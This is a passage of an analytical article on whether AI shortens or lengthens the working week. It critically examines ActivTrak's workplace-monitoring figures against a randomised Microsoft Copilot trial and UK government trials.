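ActivTrak's data cover almost all of the year in McKinsey's forecast and about half of the year in Thomson Reuters' 2025 forecast, so they are relevant to claims about current routine work. For the later forecasts, they can show at most whether a change had begun.

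It is hard to detect a four-day week from the average length of a workday. If a company closes on Fridays and its staff keep the same hours from Monday to Thursday, their average workday stays the same length. If it fits 40 hours into four ten-hour days, the average rises, even though everyone has gained a free day. Testing Yuan's forecast would require counting the days people work each week and checking that their pay had not fallen.

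Some of the forecasts are also hard to disprove because their conditions are vague. If the five-day week survives, Yuan can say that AI is not yet "very mature", and if large companies keep the eight-hour day, Cuban can say that they weren't smart. Musk's claim is clearer than it looks, because work is "optional" only for people who can live without wages. Even if robots could do most of the work in an economy, a person with rent to pay and no other income would still have to find a job.

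Critics can reply that these forecasts already matter, because employees are deciding now whether to welcome AI and companies are deciding whether to buy it. A commenter under Slashdot's *Could AI Bring Us Four-Day Workweeks?* (2026) suspected that executives spread such stories to win over staff they still need to set up the AI systems. The commenter gave no evidence for that motive, but the critics' general point is sound. Someone who accepts a new tool because she expects it to give her free time has good reason to ask whether colleagues who already use it have gained any. Their experience may give her reason not to count on a shorter week this year, though it is little guide to 2031.

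### From higher productivity to fewer hours

Weekly hours equal output divided by output per hour, so higher productivity shortens the week only if output grows more slowly than productivity. All the forecasts of shorter weeks leave out this condition. The table shows how much output per hour would have to rise for someone who works 40 hours a week to produce the same amount in less time.

| Working week | Hours | Necessary rise in output per hour |
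|---|---|---|
| An hour less each day (Cuban) | 35 | 14% |
| Four days | 32 | 25% |
| Three and a half days (Dimon) | 28 | 43% |
| Three days (Yuan) | 24 | 67% |
| Two days (Gates's question) | 16 | 150% |

Professionals expected to save five hours a week by mid-2026, which would be enough for Cuban's shorter day, and twelve hours by 2029, which would be enough for the week Dimon expects in the 2050s. If they save that much time and still work 40 hours a week, it will be because somebody chose to use the time for more work.

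Cuban is the clearest about who would decide to give workers more time. He expects employers to do it to "reward people". Yuan also talks about what companies will support, but he doesn't explain why they would give up the extra output. His finance chief, Michelle Chang, seems to expect something else. In the summary on WSJ Leadership Institute's *Zoom's CEO Predicts AI Will Lead to a Three-Day Workweek*, she foresees a shift towards "higher-value tasks", which would fill the time again. Huang assumes that companies will use the gain to work through their backlog of ideas. According to Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"*, Gates told his host that "we'll decide" what to keep for humans, but he didn't say who "we" are.

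*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that governments give employers and unions incentives to try a 32-hour week for a limited time, without loss of pay, and "hold output and service levels constant". If a trial succeeded, workers would keep the saved hours as a permanently shorter week or as paid leave. Holding output constant would turn the whole gain into time off, a step missing from the other forecasts. But the paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and The Next Web (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's head, described them as a starting point.

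Researchers who campaign for shorter hours tend to say openly that their estimates depend on AI being used to reduce working time. In 2023 the British research organisation Autonomy estimated that 8.8 million people in Britain could move to a 32-hour week within ten years without losing pay. Its research director, Will Stronge, told Fortune (2023) that the study examined what would happen if people used AI "for this particular purpose". He didn't claim that employers would choose to use it that way.

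Dan Schawbel, whose firm ran the survey with GoTo, thinks most American employers will not shorten the working week. In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026) argues that the outcome depends on labour law, unions, corporate incentives and the balance of power between employers and employees. When a company finds that its staff can process three reports in the time two used to take, he writes, it assigns a fourth. He quotes Mark Dixon, head of the office provider IWG, on when the shorter week might come: "Everyone is focused on productivity, so no time soon." Dixon reasons that companies with rising costs cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours.

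Schawbel's historical argument is weaker. He notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week, but that the American average has fallen only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today. By 1950, however, the United States had had a legal standard of 40 hours for a decade, so his starting point leaves out the change from six days to five, which is the best precedent for what Yuan expects. That change supports Schawbel's view that law matters, but it also shows that a society can turn higher productivity into a shorter week.

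### Firms that have cut hours and credited AI

A few employers have already made that choice. According to DutchNews' *Dutch software firm shifts to four-day weeks for five days pay* (2024), the software company AFAS announced in June 2024 that it would close on Fridays but still pay staff for five days, and said that AI made this possible. Its chief executive, Bas van der Veldt, said that higher profits usually go to "the owners and shareholders of a company, not the workers", and presented the shorter week as a way to change this. Nearly all staff would have Fridays off from January 2025. Leiden University's *Is part-time work for full-time pay the future?* (2024) reports that AFAS thought they should spend the day studying, looking after children or relatives, or doing voluntary work.

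Convictional, a software start-up with 12 employees, moved to a 32-hour week at full pay in June 2025. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports that Convictional's chief executive, Roger Kirkness, partly credited AI. He said that AI speeds up coding but creative problem-solving still takes time, and he wanted people to be rested for it. One employee each week still has to be on call. In Japan, SpiralAI, which develops AI services, introduced a four-day week without a pay cut on 1 June 2026. It wants to put its gains from generative AI into rest and learning and to attract staff, according to Washinmura's *SpiralAI Introduces 4-Day Work Week for Full-Time Employees with No Salary Reduction* (2026).

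These cases show that productivity gains can become free time, but they are few and unusual. All three companies make software, and SpiralAI has a commercial reason to praise AI. Axios adds that large companies find this change harder and that firms often prefer layoffs, which please investors.

It is also uncertain how much AI had to do with the shorter weeks at AFAS and Convictional, which might have managed them by shortening meetings instead. Other employers have shortened the week by different means. Schawbel describes a six-month trial in which 33 businesses gave more than 900 workers full pay for 80% of their usual time, and none of the businesses planned to go back. Microsoft's Japanese branch reported a 40% rise in productivity after it moved to a four-day week and limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people.

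## Whether workload rose: the before-and-after comparison

ActivTrak's claim that AI "does not reduce workloads" depends on its before-and-after comparison. As ActivTrak describes it, the procedure had four steps:

1. The company picked out 10,584 AI users at 376 of its customers.
2. It gave each person an adoption date, when that person began using AI.
3. It measured the time they spent in various categories of software in the 180 days before that date and the 180 days after it.
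4. It calculated by what percentage the time in each category had changed.

| Measure | Change after AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Email | +104% |
| Chat and messaging | +145% |
| Business management tools | +94% |
| Every measured work category | Between +27% and +346% |
| Categories with a decrease | None |
| Collaboration | +5% |

Comparing people with themselves before and after cancels out whatever stays the same about each person. If ActivTrak had only compared AI users with non-users, the result would have mixed any effect of AI with every other difference between the two groups, such as their jobs, seniority and habits. Newport found the study notable for this reason and thought it gave "clear insight into what changed". But things other than AI can change in a person's working life within a year, and ActivTrak has published very little about how it did the calculation.

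### What ActivTrak left out

ActivTrak's press release describes the method in a single footnote, which gives the numbers of companies and users and the length of the two periods. The report's methodology section adds nothing more.

The most important omission is how many minutes a day people spent in each category before they adopted AI. A 104% increase in email time adds about two minutes a day for someone who used to spend two minutes, and about two hours for someone who used to spend two hours. ActivTrak also doesn't name the categories at the two ends of the range, so readers can't tell what kind of software people used 346% more.

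The company also doesn't explain how it averaged. It could have added up everyone's minutes and compared the two totals, or calculated each person's percentage change and averaged those. If nine people spend an hour a day on email both before and after, and a tenth goes from one minute to a little over 11, comparing the totals gives an increase of 2%, while averaging the ten percentages gives 104%. A median, or the share of people whose email time fell, would show whether a few people account for most of the increase, but ActivTrak published neither.

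The adoption date is just as unclear. It could be the first time the software recorded a visit to ChatGPT, the start of regular use or the day the employer bought licences. ActivTrak's counts of AI users vary so much that the choice of definition probably matters. According to HRTech Edge, the company's previous annual report put the share of employees using AI at 58%, an increase of 107% in a year. That implies about 28% in 2023, but the 2026 edition gives 53% for that year.

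In a later analysis, ActivTrak followed 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations over three quarters, according to its press release of 21 July, *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026). Altemus (2026), in *Productivity Lab Findings*, puts about 43% of them in one of three stages of AI use, which leaves 57% as non-users. Four months earlier, ActivTrak had reported that 80% of employees use AI.

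The samples and periods differ, and a person who tried a chatbot once in 2025 could count as a user for that year but not for a quarter of 2026. Still, someone counted as a new user under one method may be an existing user under another. If some of the 10,584 people were already using AI that the software didn't detect, the "before" period included some AI use.

It is also unclear why the group is so small. About 131,000 people, or 80 percent of the main sample, used AI, so the comparison covers roughly one AI user in twelve, or an average of 28 per company. Requiring 180 days of records for both the before and after periods would exclude many of the others, but ActivTrak doesn't say whether it applied further conditions.

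### Adding up the categories

The published figures do allow some arithmetic. The calculations below are a reader's check and not ActivTrak's own.

If every part of a total rises by at least 27%, the total must rise by at least 27% too. Suppose the measured categories made up all of a person's productive time, and that this time was 6 hours 36 minutes a day after adoption, the main sample's average for 2025. Before adoption it would have been at most 6 hours 36 minutes divided by 1.27, or about 5 hours 12 minutes. Each person would have gained at least 84 minutes a day, or seven hours over a five-day week. This estimate applies the smallest increase to every category, although time in email and chat more than doubled.

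In the main sample, productive time rose by only 19 minutes in two years. The gap between this figure and 84 minutes doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because many people in the main sample were already using AI in 2023 and others never started. The share of users grew by 27 percentage points. If each new user had gained 84 minutes while nobody else's day changed, the average would have risen by about 23 minutes, which is close to the actual figure.

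The July analysis is a better test, because it separates users from non-users. Altemus reports that AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day and non-users 6 hours 17 minutes, and that this gap of about 17 minutes hardly changed over three quarters. If users had gained 84 minutes by adopting AI, they would have started with over an hour less productive time than non-users. The typical future AI user would have averaged around 5 hours 10 minutes a day, which ActivTrak's current default settings would class as underutilised. Yet the company describes AI adopters as high performers. It is much more likely that productive time as a whole rose by far less than 27%, and that the measured categories make up only part of it.

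Another problem is that chat time rose by 145%, but collaboration, which consists of chat and meetings, rose by only 5%. Both figures can be true if chat was a tiny part of collaboration. Unless meeting time fell, the extra chat can't have exceeded the 5% rise in collaboration, so chat made up at most about 3.4% of collaboration time before adoption (0.05 ÷ 1.45). Employees in the main sample spent 52 minutes a day on collaboration in 2025. For a group with the same average after adoption, that would mean less than two minutes of chat a day beforehand and at most about four afterwards.

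If people chatted for longer than that, meetings must have become shorter. For example, if people spent 10 minutes chatting and 40 minutes in meetings before adoption, meeting time would have to fall by 30% for collaboration as a whole to rise by only 5%. That doesn't fit well with ActivTrak's statement that no activity decreased. The 5% rise in collaboration is also below the 27% that ActivTrak gives as the smallest increase in any category. So the company presumably doesn't count collaboration as one of the "work categories", and it may have calculated the two kinds of figures differently.

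One possible reason is that ActivTrak sorts time in two ways, by the kind of software and by the pattern of work. If someone answers messages in short bursts while working on a spreadsheet, the minutes may go into the chat category but count as multitasking instead of collaboration. ActivTrak hasn't said whether this happened.

### How the percentages could be so large

Most of the innocent explanations for the large percentages are compatible with one another, and several may be true at once.

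The measured categories may fill only a small part of the working day, even if the increases in them are real. Suppose adopters gained a total of 17 minutes of productive time a day, equal to the gap between users and non-users in July, and their time in other software stayed the same. Every category rose by at least 27%, so together they would have filled at most 63 minutes a day before adoption. If time in them roughly doubled, they would have filled about 17 minutes.

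Small baselines would have the same effect on a single category. If someone's use of the company's expenses program rises from one minute a day to four and a half, that is a 350% increase, slightly more than the highest figure ActivTrak published. Averaging individual percentages makes this worse, because a person who starts from almost nothing can have an enormous increase, while nobody's time can fall by more than 100%.

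Incomplete records could make every category appear to rise at once. If ActivTrak added up the hours in each period, an employee monitored for only 90 days before adoption would appear to do twice as much of everything afterwards, even if their days hadn't changed. The company may have avoided this by using daily averages or by including only people with full records for both periods. The small rise in collaboration is evidence against this explanation, because missing days would have inflated collaboration too, unless ActivTrak calculated it differently. Earlier records could also be incomplete if the software later recognised more applications or an administrator classified more of them.

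Some people's workloads may really have risen, but because of a new job or a promotion rather than AI. A new employee has few colleagues to write to in the first weeks and little access to the firm's systems. Six months later, she has a full inbox and may also have started using ChatGPT. Promotion has a similar effect, since managers tend to spend more time on messages, approvals and budgets than the people they manage.

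The published material can rule out very little of this. The categories are very unlikely to cover the whole productive day, and chat can't have been a large part of collaboration if meeting time held steady and ActivTrak measured both in the same way. Small baselines, averaged percentages and changes of job all remain possible, and missing records are less likely but still possible. ActivTrak could settle most of these questions with one more table of the average and median minutes per day in each category before and after adoption.

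### Whether AI caused the increases

Even if people did spend twice as long on email, ActivTrak would need to know what would have happened without AI. The usual way to estimate this is to follow a comparison group of similar people who did not adopt AI over the same months. If their email time rose by 80%, AI could account for only a small part of the 104% increase. ActivTrak has records of many non-users, but it published a comparison with them only for focus time, not for email or chat.

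*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared how many pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, developers at one company submitted before and after adopting AI. The number rose by about 36% at adoption, but the increase shrank to about 15% once the study adjusted for month-to-month changes that affected everyone. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from those changes rather than from the individual developer's decision to use AI.

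ActivTrak's data would need a similar correction, because work at its customers was changing anyway. Time spent on collaboration in the main sample rose by a third between 2023 and 2025, and some of that increase may be unrelated to AI. If a company moves its discussions from the telephone to a chat application, everyone's chat time goes up, including that of people who started using ChatGPT in the same half-year.

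Even with a comparison group, timing would be a problem, because people choose when to start using AI, and many probably start because they have more to do. A purchasing manager, for example, might take over a second region and have twice as many suppliers, which means more email, more messages from colleagues and more orders to approve in the accounting system. A week later, he starts using a chatbot to help him keep up. A before-and-after comparison would show his time in email, chat and business software roughly doubling after he adopted AI, even if the chatbot saved him an hour a day compared with working without it.

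ActivTrak's own explanation of the data makes this more plausible. In its report, the company attributes the increases to high-performing employees who are adopting AI "and doing more". Altemus likewise writes that such employees "clearly lead the way" and use AI to take on more work. But employers tend to give high performers more responsibility whether or not those employees use AI. If high performers also adopt AI earlier than others, some of the growth in their workload after adoption would have happened anyway.

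A month-by-month chart would help separate these possibilities. If email time was already climbing in the two months before people adopted AI, the tool can't have started the increase. If it was flat for half a year and then rose as soon as they began, AI is a more likely cause, though a new project could produce the same pattern. ActivTrak has the data for such a chart, but it published only one figure for each category.

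### Whether a few minutes of AI can double email time

In the main sample, employees spent an average of 0.8% of their total hours in AI tools in 2025. If that average includes the fifth of employees who don't use AI, the average user spent about 1%, or roughly four minutes a day. It would be surprising if so little use doubled the time people spend on email. For someone who used to spend half an hour a day on email, a 104% increase means 31 extra minutes, so each minute in an AI tool would have to create nearly eight minutes of email. The same four minutes would also have to account for the increases in chat, business software and everything else.

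The best reply is that a few minutes of use can create hours of work for several people. A manager can spend three minutes getting a chatbot to turn her notes into a two-page proposal, send it to twelve colleagues and spend an hour answering their comments. Without the chatbot, she might have just mentioned the idea at lunch. If her colleagues do the same, everyone has more to read. The people in the before-and-after sample may also have used AI more than the average employee, and ActivTrak may have missed some of their use of AI features in other programs.

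This reply shows that a large effect is possible, but it is more convincing for email and chat than for business management tools, where time rose by 94%. A chatbot can draft a dozen messages in a minute, but it is harder to see how it would nearly double the time someone spends in payroll or accounting software. A bigger job would explain all three increases.

The part of the reply about colleagues also has a weakness. If other people's AI-written messages are filling inboxes, they also reach people who don't use AI, and they don't start arriving when the recipient first uses ChatGPT. This effect could matter for working life, but comparing each person's workload before and after they adopted AI is a poor way to detect it.

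### A randomised trial of Copilot

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because people are given the tool at random. Those who are about to become busier are as likely to be in one group as in the other. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports such a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs. The trial included 7,137 office workers at 66 firms in various industries, most of them in the United States or Europe.

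Each firm chose which workers would take part and randomly assigned Copilot licences to some of them. The first firm did this in September 2023 and the last in April 2024. The researchers had records for at least four months before the licences were assigned and up to 24 weeks after. The two groups had been very similar beforehand, when those who would get Copilot spent 11.6 hours a week on email and those who would not spent 11.7. Like ActivTrak, the researchers used automatic records of activity and didn't see what anyone wrote.

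They calculated two effects. The simpler one compares everyone who received a Copilot licence, whether or not they used it, with everyone who didn't receive one. The other estimates the effect on regular users by attributing the whole difference between the groups to the people who used Copilot often.

| Per week | Average before | Effect of receiving a licence | Estimated effect of regular use | Clearly different from zero? |
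|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email time in Outlook | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours | Yes |
| Email threads answered | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.24 | No |
| Scheduled meetings in Teams | 5.22 hours | +0.08 hours | +0.19 hours | No |
| Time in Word | 1.63 hours | +0.11 hours | +0.24 hours | No |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 | No |

Time spent on email fell by 11% among people with a licence, and by an estimated 31% among regular users. The drop appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. The 31% estimate is less certain because it includes any time that occasional users saved, as if regular users had saved it. Dillon and colleagues also estimated a saving of two hours a week in the second half of the trial, using a broader definition of users that covered 80% of people with licences.

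Meetings and document writing barely changed. The workers finished documents they wrote with colleagues sooner, by almost two days out of twelve, but they didn't complete noticeably more documents overall. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports that people with Copilot created modestly more Word documents and read other people's documents more often, which suggests some extra activity but nothing close to a doubling.

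Dillon and colleagues give two possible reasons why email time fell and meeting time did not. The first is that when a tool makes a task quicker, people may do the same amount of it in less time, or they may do more of it. For email the first effect may have been stronger, while for meetings the two may have cancelled out, for example if better summaries encouraged people to hold more brainstorming sessions. The second reason is that people can change how they handle their own inboxes, but a shorter meeting needs the agreement of everyone in it. They find more support for this second reason, since time in recurring meetings didn't change either.

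Participants in the trial spent 11.65 hours a week on email, or 2 hours 20 minutes a day. For people like them, a 104% increase would add another 12 hours a week, or nearly two and a half hours a day. ActivTrak's users have only 17 minutes more productive time than its non-users. So either the people in the before-and-after sample had spent far less time on email than those in the trial, or the 104% doesn't describe a doubling of the group's total email time, or time spent on other work must have fallen a good deal. The two companies count email time differently, since Microsoft's measure includes gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages, but that can hardly explain the whole discrepancy.

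The trial also has weaknesses. Microsoft sells Copilot and worked with the firms to run the experiment, so it had an interest in finding savings. The trial also measures email time only from when a person opens a message. If a worker reads Copilot's summary of ten messages and opens only two, the time she spends reading the summary isn't counted. Participants with a licence opened about 5% fewer emails, so part of the measured saving may be reading time that wasn't counted.

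Other differences also limit how far the trial can count against ActivTrak. It tested an early version of Copilot, an assistant that works inside the email program, while most of the AI time in ActivTrak's data was in ChatGPT. And few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole office produces more text. The researchers did split the participants by the share of their close colleagues who had licences. In the half with higher shares, which averaged 37%, email time fell by 1.43 hours a week, compared with 1.16 hours in the other half. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that colleagues with AI create extra email.

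The trial is still the stronger evidence about cause. ActivTrak's sample is larger and its data run to the end of 2025, but neither advantage makes up for the fact that people chose when to adopt AI. The trial makes it hard to believe that giving people AI normally doubles their email time, though it doesn't prove that ActivTrak's figures are wrong.

### Newer trials

British government departments have since tested Copilot on their own staff. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random across different roles. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants said they saved 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour. HMRC had already lowered this estimate to allow for uneven use and the likelihood that enthusiasts are keener to answer surveys. The HMRC figure is close to the 1.3 hours of email time in the Microsoft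 trial, but it covers all tasks and depends on what people remember.

The Department for Work and Pensions compared people who had Copilot with people who didn't, but did not assign them at random, so it had to adjust for confounding variables, which are characteristics linked both to having the tool and to the outcome. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports that the trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025, with surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, and that the analysts adjusted for occupation, attitudes to AI and demographic traits such as age. Ninety percent of users said that Copilot helped them save time. Such adjustments can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as whether someone's job was about to grow.

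The trade department's trial produced the best evidence for ActivTrak's side, because AI created tasks in it as well as shortening them. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that staff saved small amounts of time on most tasks, and the most on writing, but spent longer than they otherwise would have on scheduling and generating images. This was usually because Copilot's results were poor or because staff wouldn't have taken on the task without the tool. For example, someone might make a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none.

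None of these departments published before-and-after figures for recorded time in email or chat, so their results can't directly confirm or refute ActivTrak's percentages. They do suggest modest time savings on existing tasks and some new tasks that nobody had asked for.

### Why more time in an application is not more workload

The Copilot trial also shows that time and workload can change separately. Participants answered almost exactly as many email conversations as before but spent less time in Outlook. If the number of conversations is a rough measure of their email workload, that workload stayed the same while the hours they spent on it fell. ActivTrak would have recorded only the fall in time.

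For the same reason, an increase in every category doesn't mean that AI saved no time. Burleigh wrote that there was no activity in which AI "actually saved users time", but ActivTrak's software doesn't measure how long a task takes. If a tool cuts the time someone needs to write an email from six minutes to three, and she goes from writing five a day to twelve, she saves three minutes on each email but spends six more minutes a day on email in total. The extra seven emails add to her activity, but they add to her workload only if she has to write them, rather than choosing to because it has become easy.

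Automatic records have a further bias when people work faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* warns that its measures exaggerate any increase in developers' hours, because each additional piece of work leaves another timestamp. ActivTrak's software measures time differently, but it also depends on keyboard activity. If a lawyer thinks for 20 minutes before typing a paragraph, the software counts only the first seven. If she instead spends those 20 minutes correcting a chatbot's draft, it counts all of them. Her recorded time rises by 13 minutes, though she has worked just as long.

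People may not notice such changes, either. *Evolving with AI* (2026) examined two years of detailed logs from 800 professional developers and surveyed 62 people. According to the logs, AI users wrote and edited significantly more code. Users in the survey said they had become more productive but reported little change otherwise. This may mean that people overlook how much their work has grown, which is an argument for measurements like ActivTrak's. It may also mean that a large rise in recorded activity need not feel like a heavier load.

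To find out whether workload rose, ActivTrak would have to combine its records with counts of the work each employee has to handle, such as invoices, support requests or contracts. Many companies already keep such counts. If employees had 20% more cases after adopting AI, while the number stayed the same for similar colleagues without AI, that would be good evidence of a heavier workload, even if the time they spent on email had not changed.

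## Whether the working day grew shorter or longer

The average workday in ActivTrak's main sample became slightly shorter despite the heavier workload. ActivTrak published the time of first activity, the length of the workday and productive time for 2023 and 2025. The two rows marked as calculated are derived from those figures.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activity | 8:02 a.m. | 7:48 a.m. | 14 minutes earlier |
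| Last activity (calculated) | 4:55 p.m. | 4:32 p.m. | 23 minutes earlier |
| Workday | 8 h 53 min | 8 h 44 min | −9 minutes |
| Productive time | 6 h 17 min | 6 h 36 min | +19 minutes |
| Rest of the workday (calculated) | 2 h 36 min | 2 h 8 min | −28 minutes |

### How a shorter day can contain more recorded work

People started earlier, finished earlier by a larger margin, and had fewer or shorter gaps in between. ActivTrak also reports that productive time stayed at 95% of screen time, which leaves only about 20 minutes a day in both years for shopping, news and other unproductive computer use. Nearly all of the 28 minutes therefore came out of time away from the keyboard.

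Employees may have worked more within a shorter day by taking shorter lunches, or they may have moved conversations from the corridor to video calls, in which case they may have worked no more than before. ActivTrak's data can't separate these explanations, but the move to video calls could account for much of the change, because collaboration grew by 13 minutes a day and multitasking by 10, while focus time fell by 4.

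It is also doubtful that AI shortened the day. ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), the press release for the previous edition, reports that the average workday shrank by 36 minutes between 2022 and 2024, to 8 hours 44 minutes, which implies a 2022 average of about 9 hours 20 minutes. If the two editions are comparable, the average fell by 27 minutes between 2022 and 2023 and another 9 by 2024, and did not fall in 2025. Most of the decline came when AI tools took up 0.1% of hours, or less than half a minute a day. The comparison is rough because the earlier edition covered 218,900 employees at 777 companies, while the later one covered fewer employees at more companies.

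### Weekend work

Other figures in the same report point towards longer hours. Productive time on Saturdays rose 46%, from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes "per worker". On Sundays it rose 58%, from 2 hours 30 minutes to 3 hours 58 minutes.

These averages almost certainly cover only the people who worked on those days. If they covered all employees, the typical person in the main sample would do 8 hours 35 minutes of productive work every weekend, on top of 33 hours from Monday to Friday, which would hardly fit with ActivTrak's finding that only 7% of employees were overutilised. In its 2025 release, ActivTrak put the share of employees who work on weekends at 5%. If that share still held in 2025, Saturday work averaged about 14 minutes per employee.

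Without the share of employees who worked weekends each year, nobody can tell whether total weekend work grew. If four people work on Saturdays, two on regular five-hour shifts and two answering email for an hour and 20 minutes, they average 3 hours 10 minutes, as in 2023. If the two who only answer email stop, the average rises to five hours, although nobody works longer and two people work less. In ActivTrak's data, total Saturday work would have fallen if the share of employees doing any had dropped by about a third. If the share grew, total Saturday work rose by more than 46%, but from a low level. According to the 2025 release, the share has grown by 9% since 2023, which makes a real increase more likely.

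ActivTrak's own figure of 5% suggests a small group, although the company writes that this "isn't a story about a small group of workaholics". Elsewhere the report says more carefully that Saturday work has become a regular part of the week "for some". Some of these people may have jobs with weekend shifts. ActivTrak allowed for this in its later October study, which doesn't count two hours or more of productive time on a weekend day as after-hours work because it may be part of someone's normal schedule. The average Saturday in the March report is more than twice as long as that two-hour threshold.

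ActivTrak also warns of possible "edge cases around timezone conversion" in the report's average start and end times for Saturdays and Sundays. Five o'clock on a Friday afternoon in Los Angeles is already Saturday in London, so a conversion error could record the end of someone's working week as a very early start on Saturday. The average Saturday start did move from 8:35 to 7:11 a.m., and the Sunday start from 12:24 p.m. to 10:58 a.m. To produce this trend, such errors would have to become more common over the three years, for instance because ActivTrak gained customers with staff in more countries. The company applies the warning only to start and end times, but activity assigned to the wrong day would distort the weekend hours too.

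None of the weekend figures separates AI users from non-users. They are evidence about working time, but not about AI.

### The October study

On 29 October 2026, ActivTrak published an analysis that did compare the two groups. It covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from 1 April to 25 September. It divided AI users into light, regular and heavy users, defining heavy use as more than 45 minutes a day over at least five sessions. The results below come from Sugue (2026), *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study*, and Tech Times UK.

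| Measure | Non-users | AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Average workday | 7.6 hours | 8.4 to 9.1 hours |
| After-hours work | Not given | Heavy users: 18 minutes a day more than non-users |
| Share of the workday outside scheduled hours | 31.9% | Heavy users: 32.3% |
| Switches between applications, per hour | 0.95 | Heavy users: 1.1 |
| Uninterrupted focus session | Not given | Light users: 48.2 minutes; heavy users: 37.8 minutes |
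| Formal meetings, share of work time | 5% | Heavy users: 3% |

The headline figure of 90 minutes is the difference between 7.6 hours and the longest average among the groups of AI users. The smallest difference is 48 minutes. The workday includes breaks, so a workday that is 90 minutes longer does not necessarily mean 90 minutes more work.

*Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) links the 90 minutes to heavy users, but ActivTrak's other figures suggest that people who used AI less worked the longest days. If non-users spent 31.9% of a 7.6-hour workday outside scheduled hours, that was about 2 hours 25 minutes. Heavy users spent 18 minutes more, or about 2 hours 43 minutes. If that was 32.3% of their workday, they worked about 8.4 hours, which is the bottom of the range. This would be evidence against AI as the cause, because the heaviest users would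 probably show the largest effect. The calculation fails, however, if ActivTrak's percentages are shares of productive time instead of the whole workday.

On weekdays, ActivTrak counted productive screen time before the scheduled start or after the scheduled end as after-hours work. It is hard to believe that people with a 7.6-hour workday do nearly a third of their work outside their agreed hours. More likely, many of them keep different hours from the schedule in the software. The after-hours shares are also nearly the same for both groups, so heavy users' extra 18 minutes mostly reflect a longer day overall, not a greater tendency to work in the evening.

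Heavy users also switched applications only slightly more often than non-users, by 0.15 times an hour, or about one extra switch a day. ActivTrak found a much larger gap between users of different kinds of AI tool. People whose AI tools are built into their main application switched 0.6 times an hour, while people who use AI in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times. ActivTrak called the extra effort a "swivel-chair tax". But people who use the two kinds of tool also tend to have different jobs. Software engineers, who more often had built-in tools, spent 78.5% of their active time in coding applications. Operations managers, who relied more on browser tools, switched 4.1 times an hour when they had a lot to coordinate, and they would probably have switched often without AI.

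*Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use* (2026), an analysis of 103 million records of application use, supports this reading. People used AI on days when their work was already more fragmented than usual, but after using it they worked in fewer applications and stayed in each one longer. Comparing whole days would therefore make AI look like a cause of fragmentation, but the order of events within the day suggests that AI may have reduced it.

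### Why the difference doesn't show that AI lengthened anyone's day

The October study compared different people, not the same people before and after they adopted AI. If more of the AI users worked full-time, that alone could produce a large gap in the average workday. Suppose the workday is 8.5 hours for full-time employees and 5 hours for part-time employees, whether or not they use AI. If all the AI users are full-time and a quarter of the non-users are part-time, the average is 8.5 hours for users and about 7.6 for non-users, even though AI hasn't lengthened anyone's workday.

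Job type, seniority and work location could work in the same way. A manager may work longer hours than her assistant and have more reports to summarise with a chatbot. In the March report, employees who split a single day between home and office had the longest workdays, at 9 hours 45 minutes, but the lowest productive time, probably because the journey falls between their first and last activity. If such employees use AI more often, AI users' average workday will be longer. The published accounts of the October study mention no adjustment for these differences.

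Long days can also put people in the heavy-user group, even if AI has no effect on their hours. Someone who is at the computer for ten hours has more opportunity than someone who is there for six to reach the 45 minutes and five sessions of AI use that define a heavy user.

A comparison with the March report suggests that the non-users were the unusual group. The average workday in the main sample was 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025, in the middle of the range for AI users. Non-users averaged over an hour less. The samples differ, but studying why some employees have such short days might explain more of the gap than studying AI.

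ActivTrak's headline, that AI users "have" longer workdays, is accurate. In the same release, Gabriela Mauch went further, saying that AI "contributes to longer workdays". Journalists were divided. The phrase "end up working" in Wilkins' headline implies that the longer days came after the AI use, and PCWPlus stated that AI lengthens working days. Moore (2026), in *The goal can't simply be AI usage*, turned the longer span into "90 minutes extra every day". Gil (2026), in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, chose a similar headline but gave three possible explanations in the article: people who work long hours may be more likely to adopt AI, AI may encourage them to take on more, or sorting through its poor output may take extra time. Tech Times UK also noted that the analysis doesn't establish a cause.

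The randomised Copilot trial avoids the problem. A version of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports that people who used the tool spent less time working outside regular hours. This is better evidence about after-hours work than ActivTrak's 18-minute figure, though the trial tested an early version of Copilot.

### Eight minutes, 90 minutes and a shorter day

The eight-minute gap between AI users and other employees that ForkLog reported in March appears in ActivTrak's release from a year earlier, which used data from January 2022 to December 2024, but not in the text of the 2026 report. ForkLog or its source probably took it from the earlier release. In that data, AI users also had 17 more minutes of collaboration, 8 more of multitasking and 27 fewer of focus time. If ActivTrak already defined productive time as the sum of the three, AI users did about two fewer minutes of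 productive work, even though their day was slightly longer.

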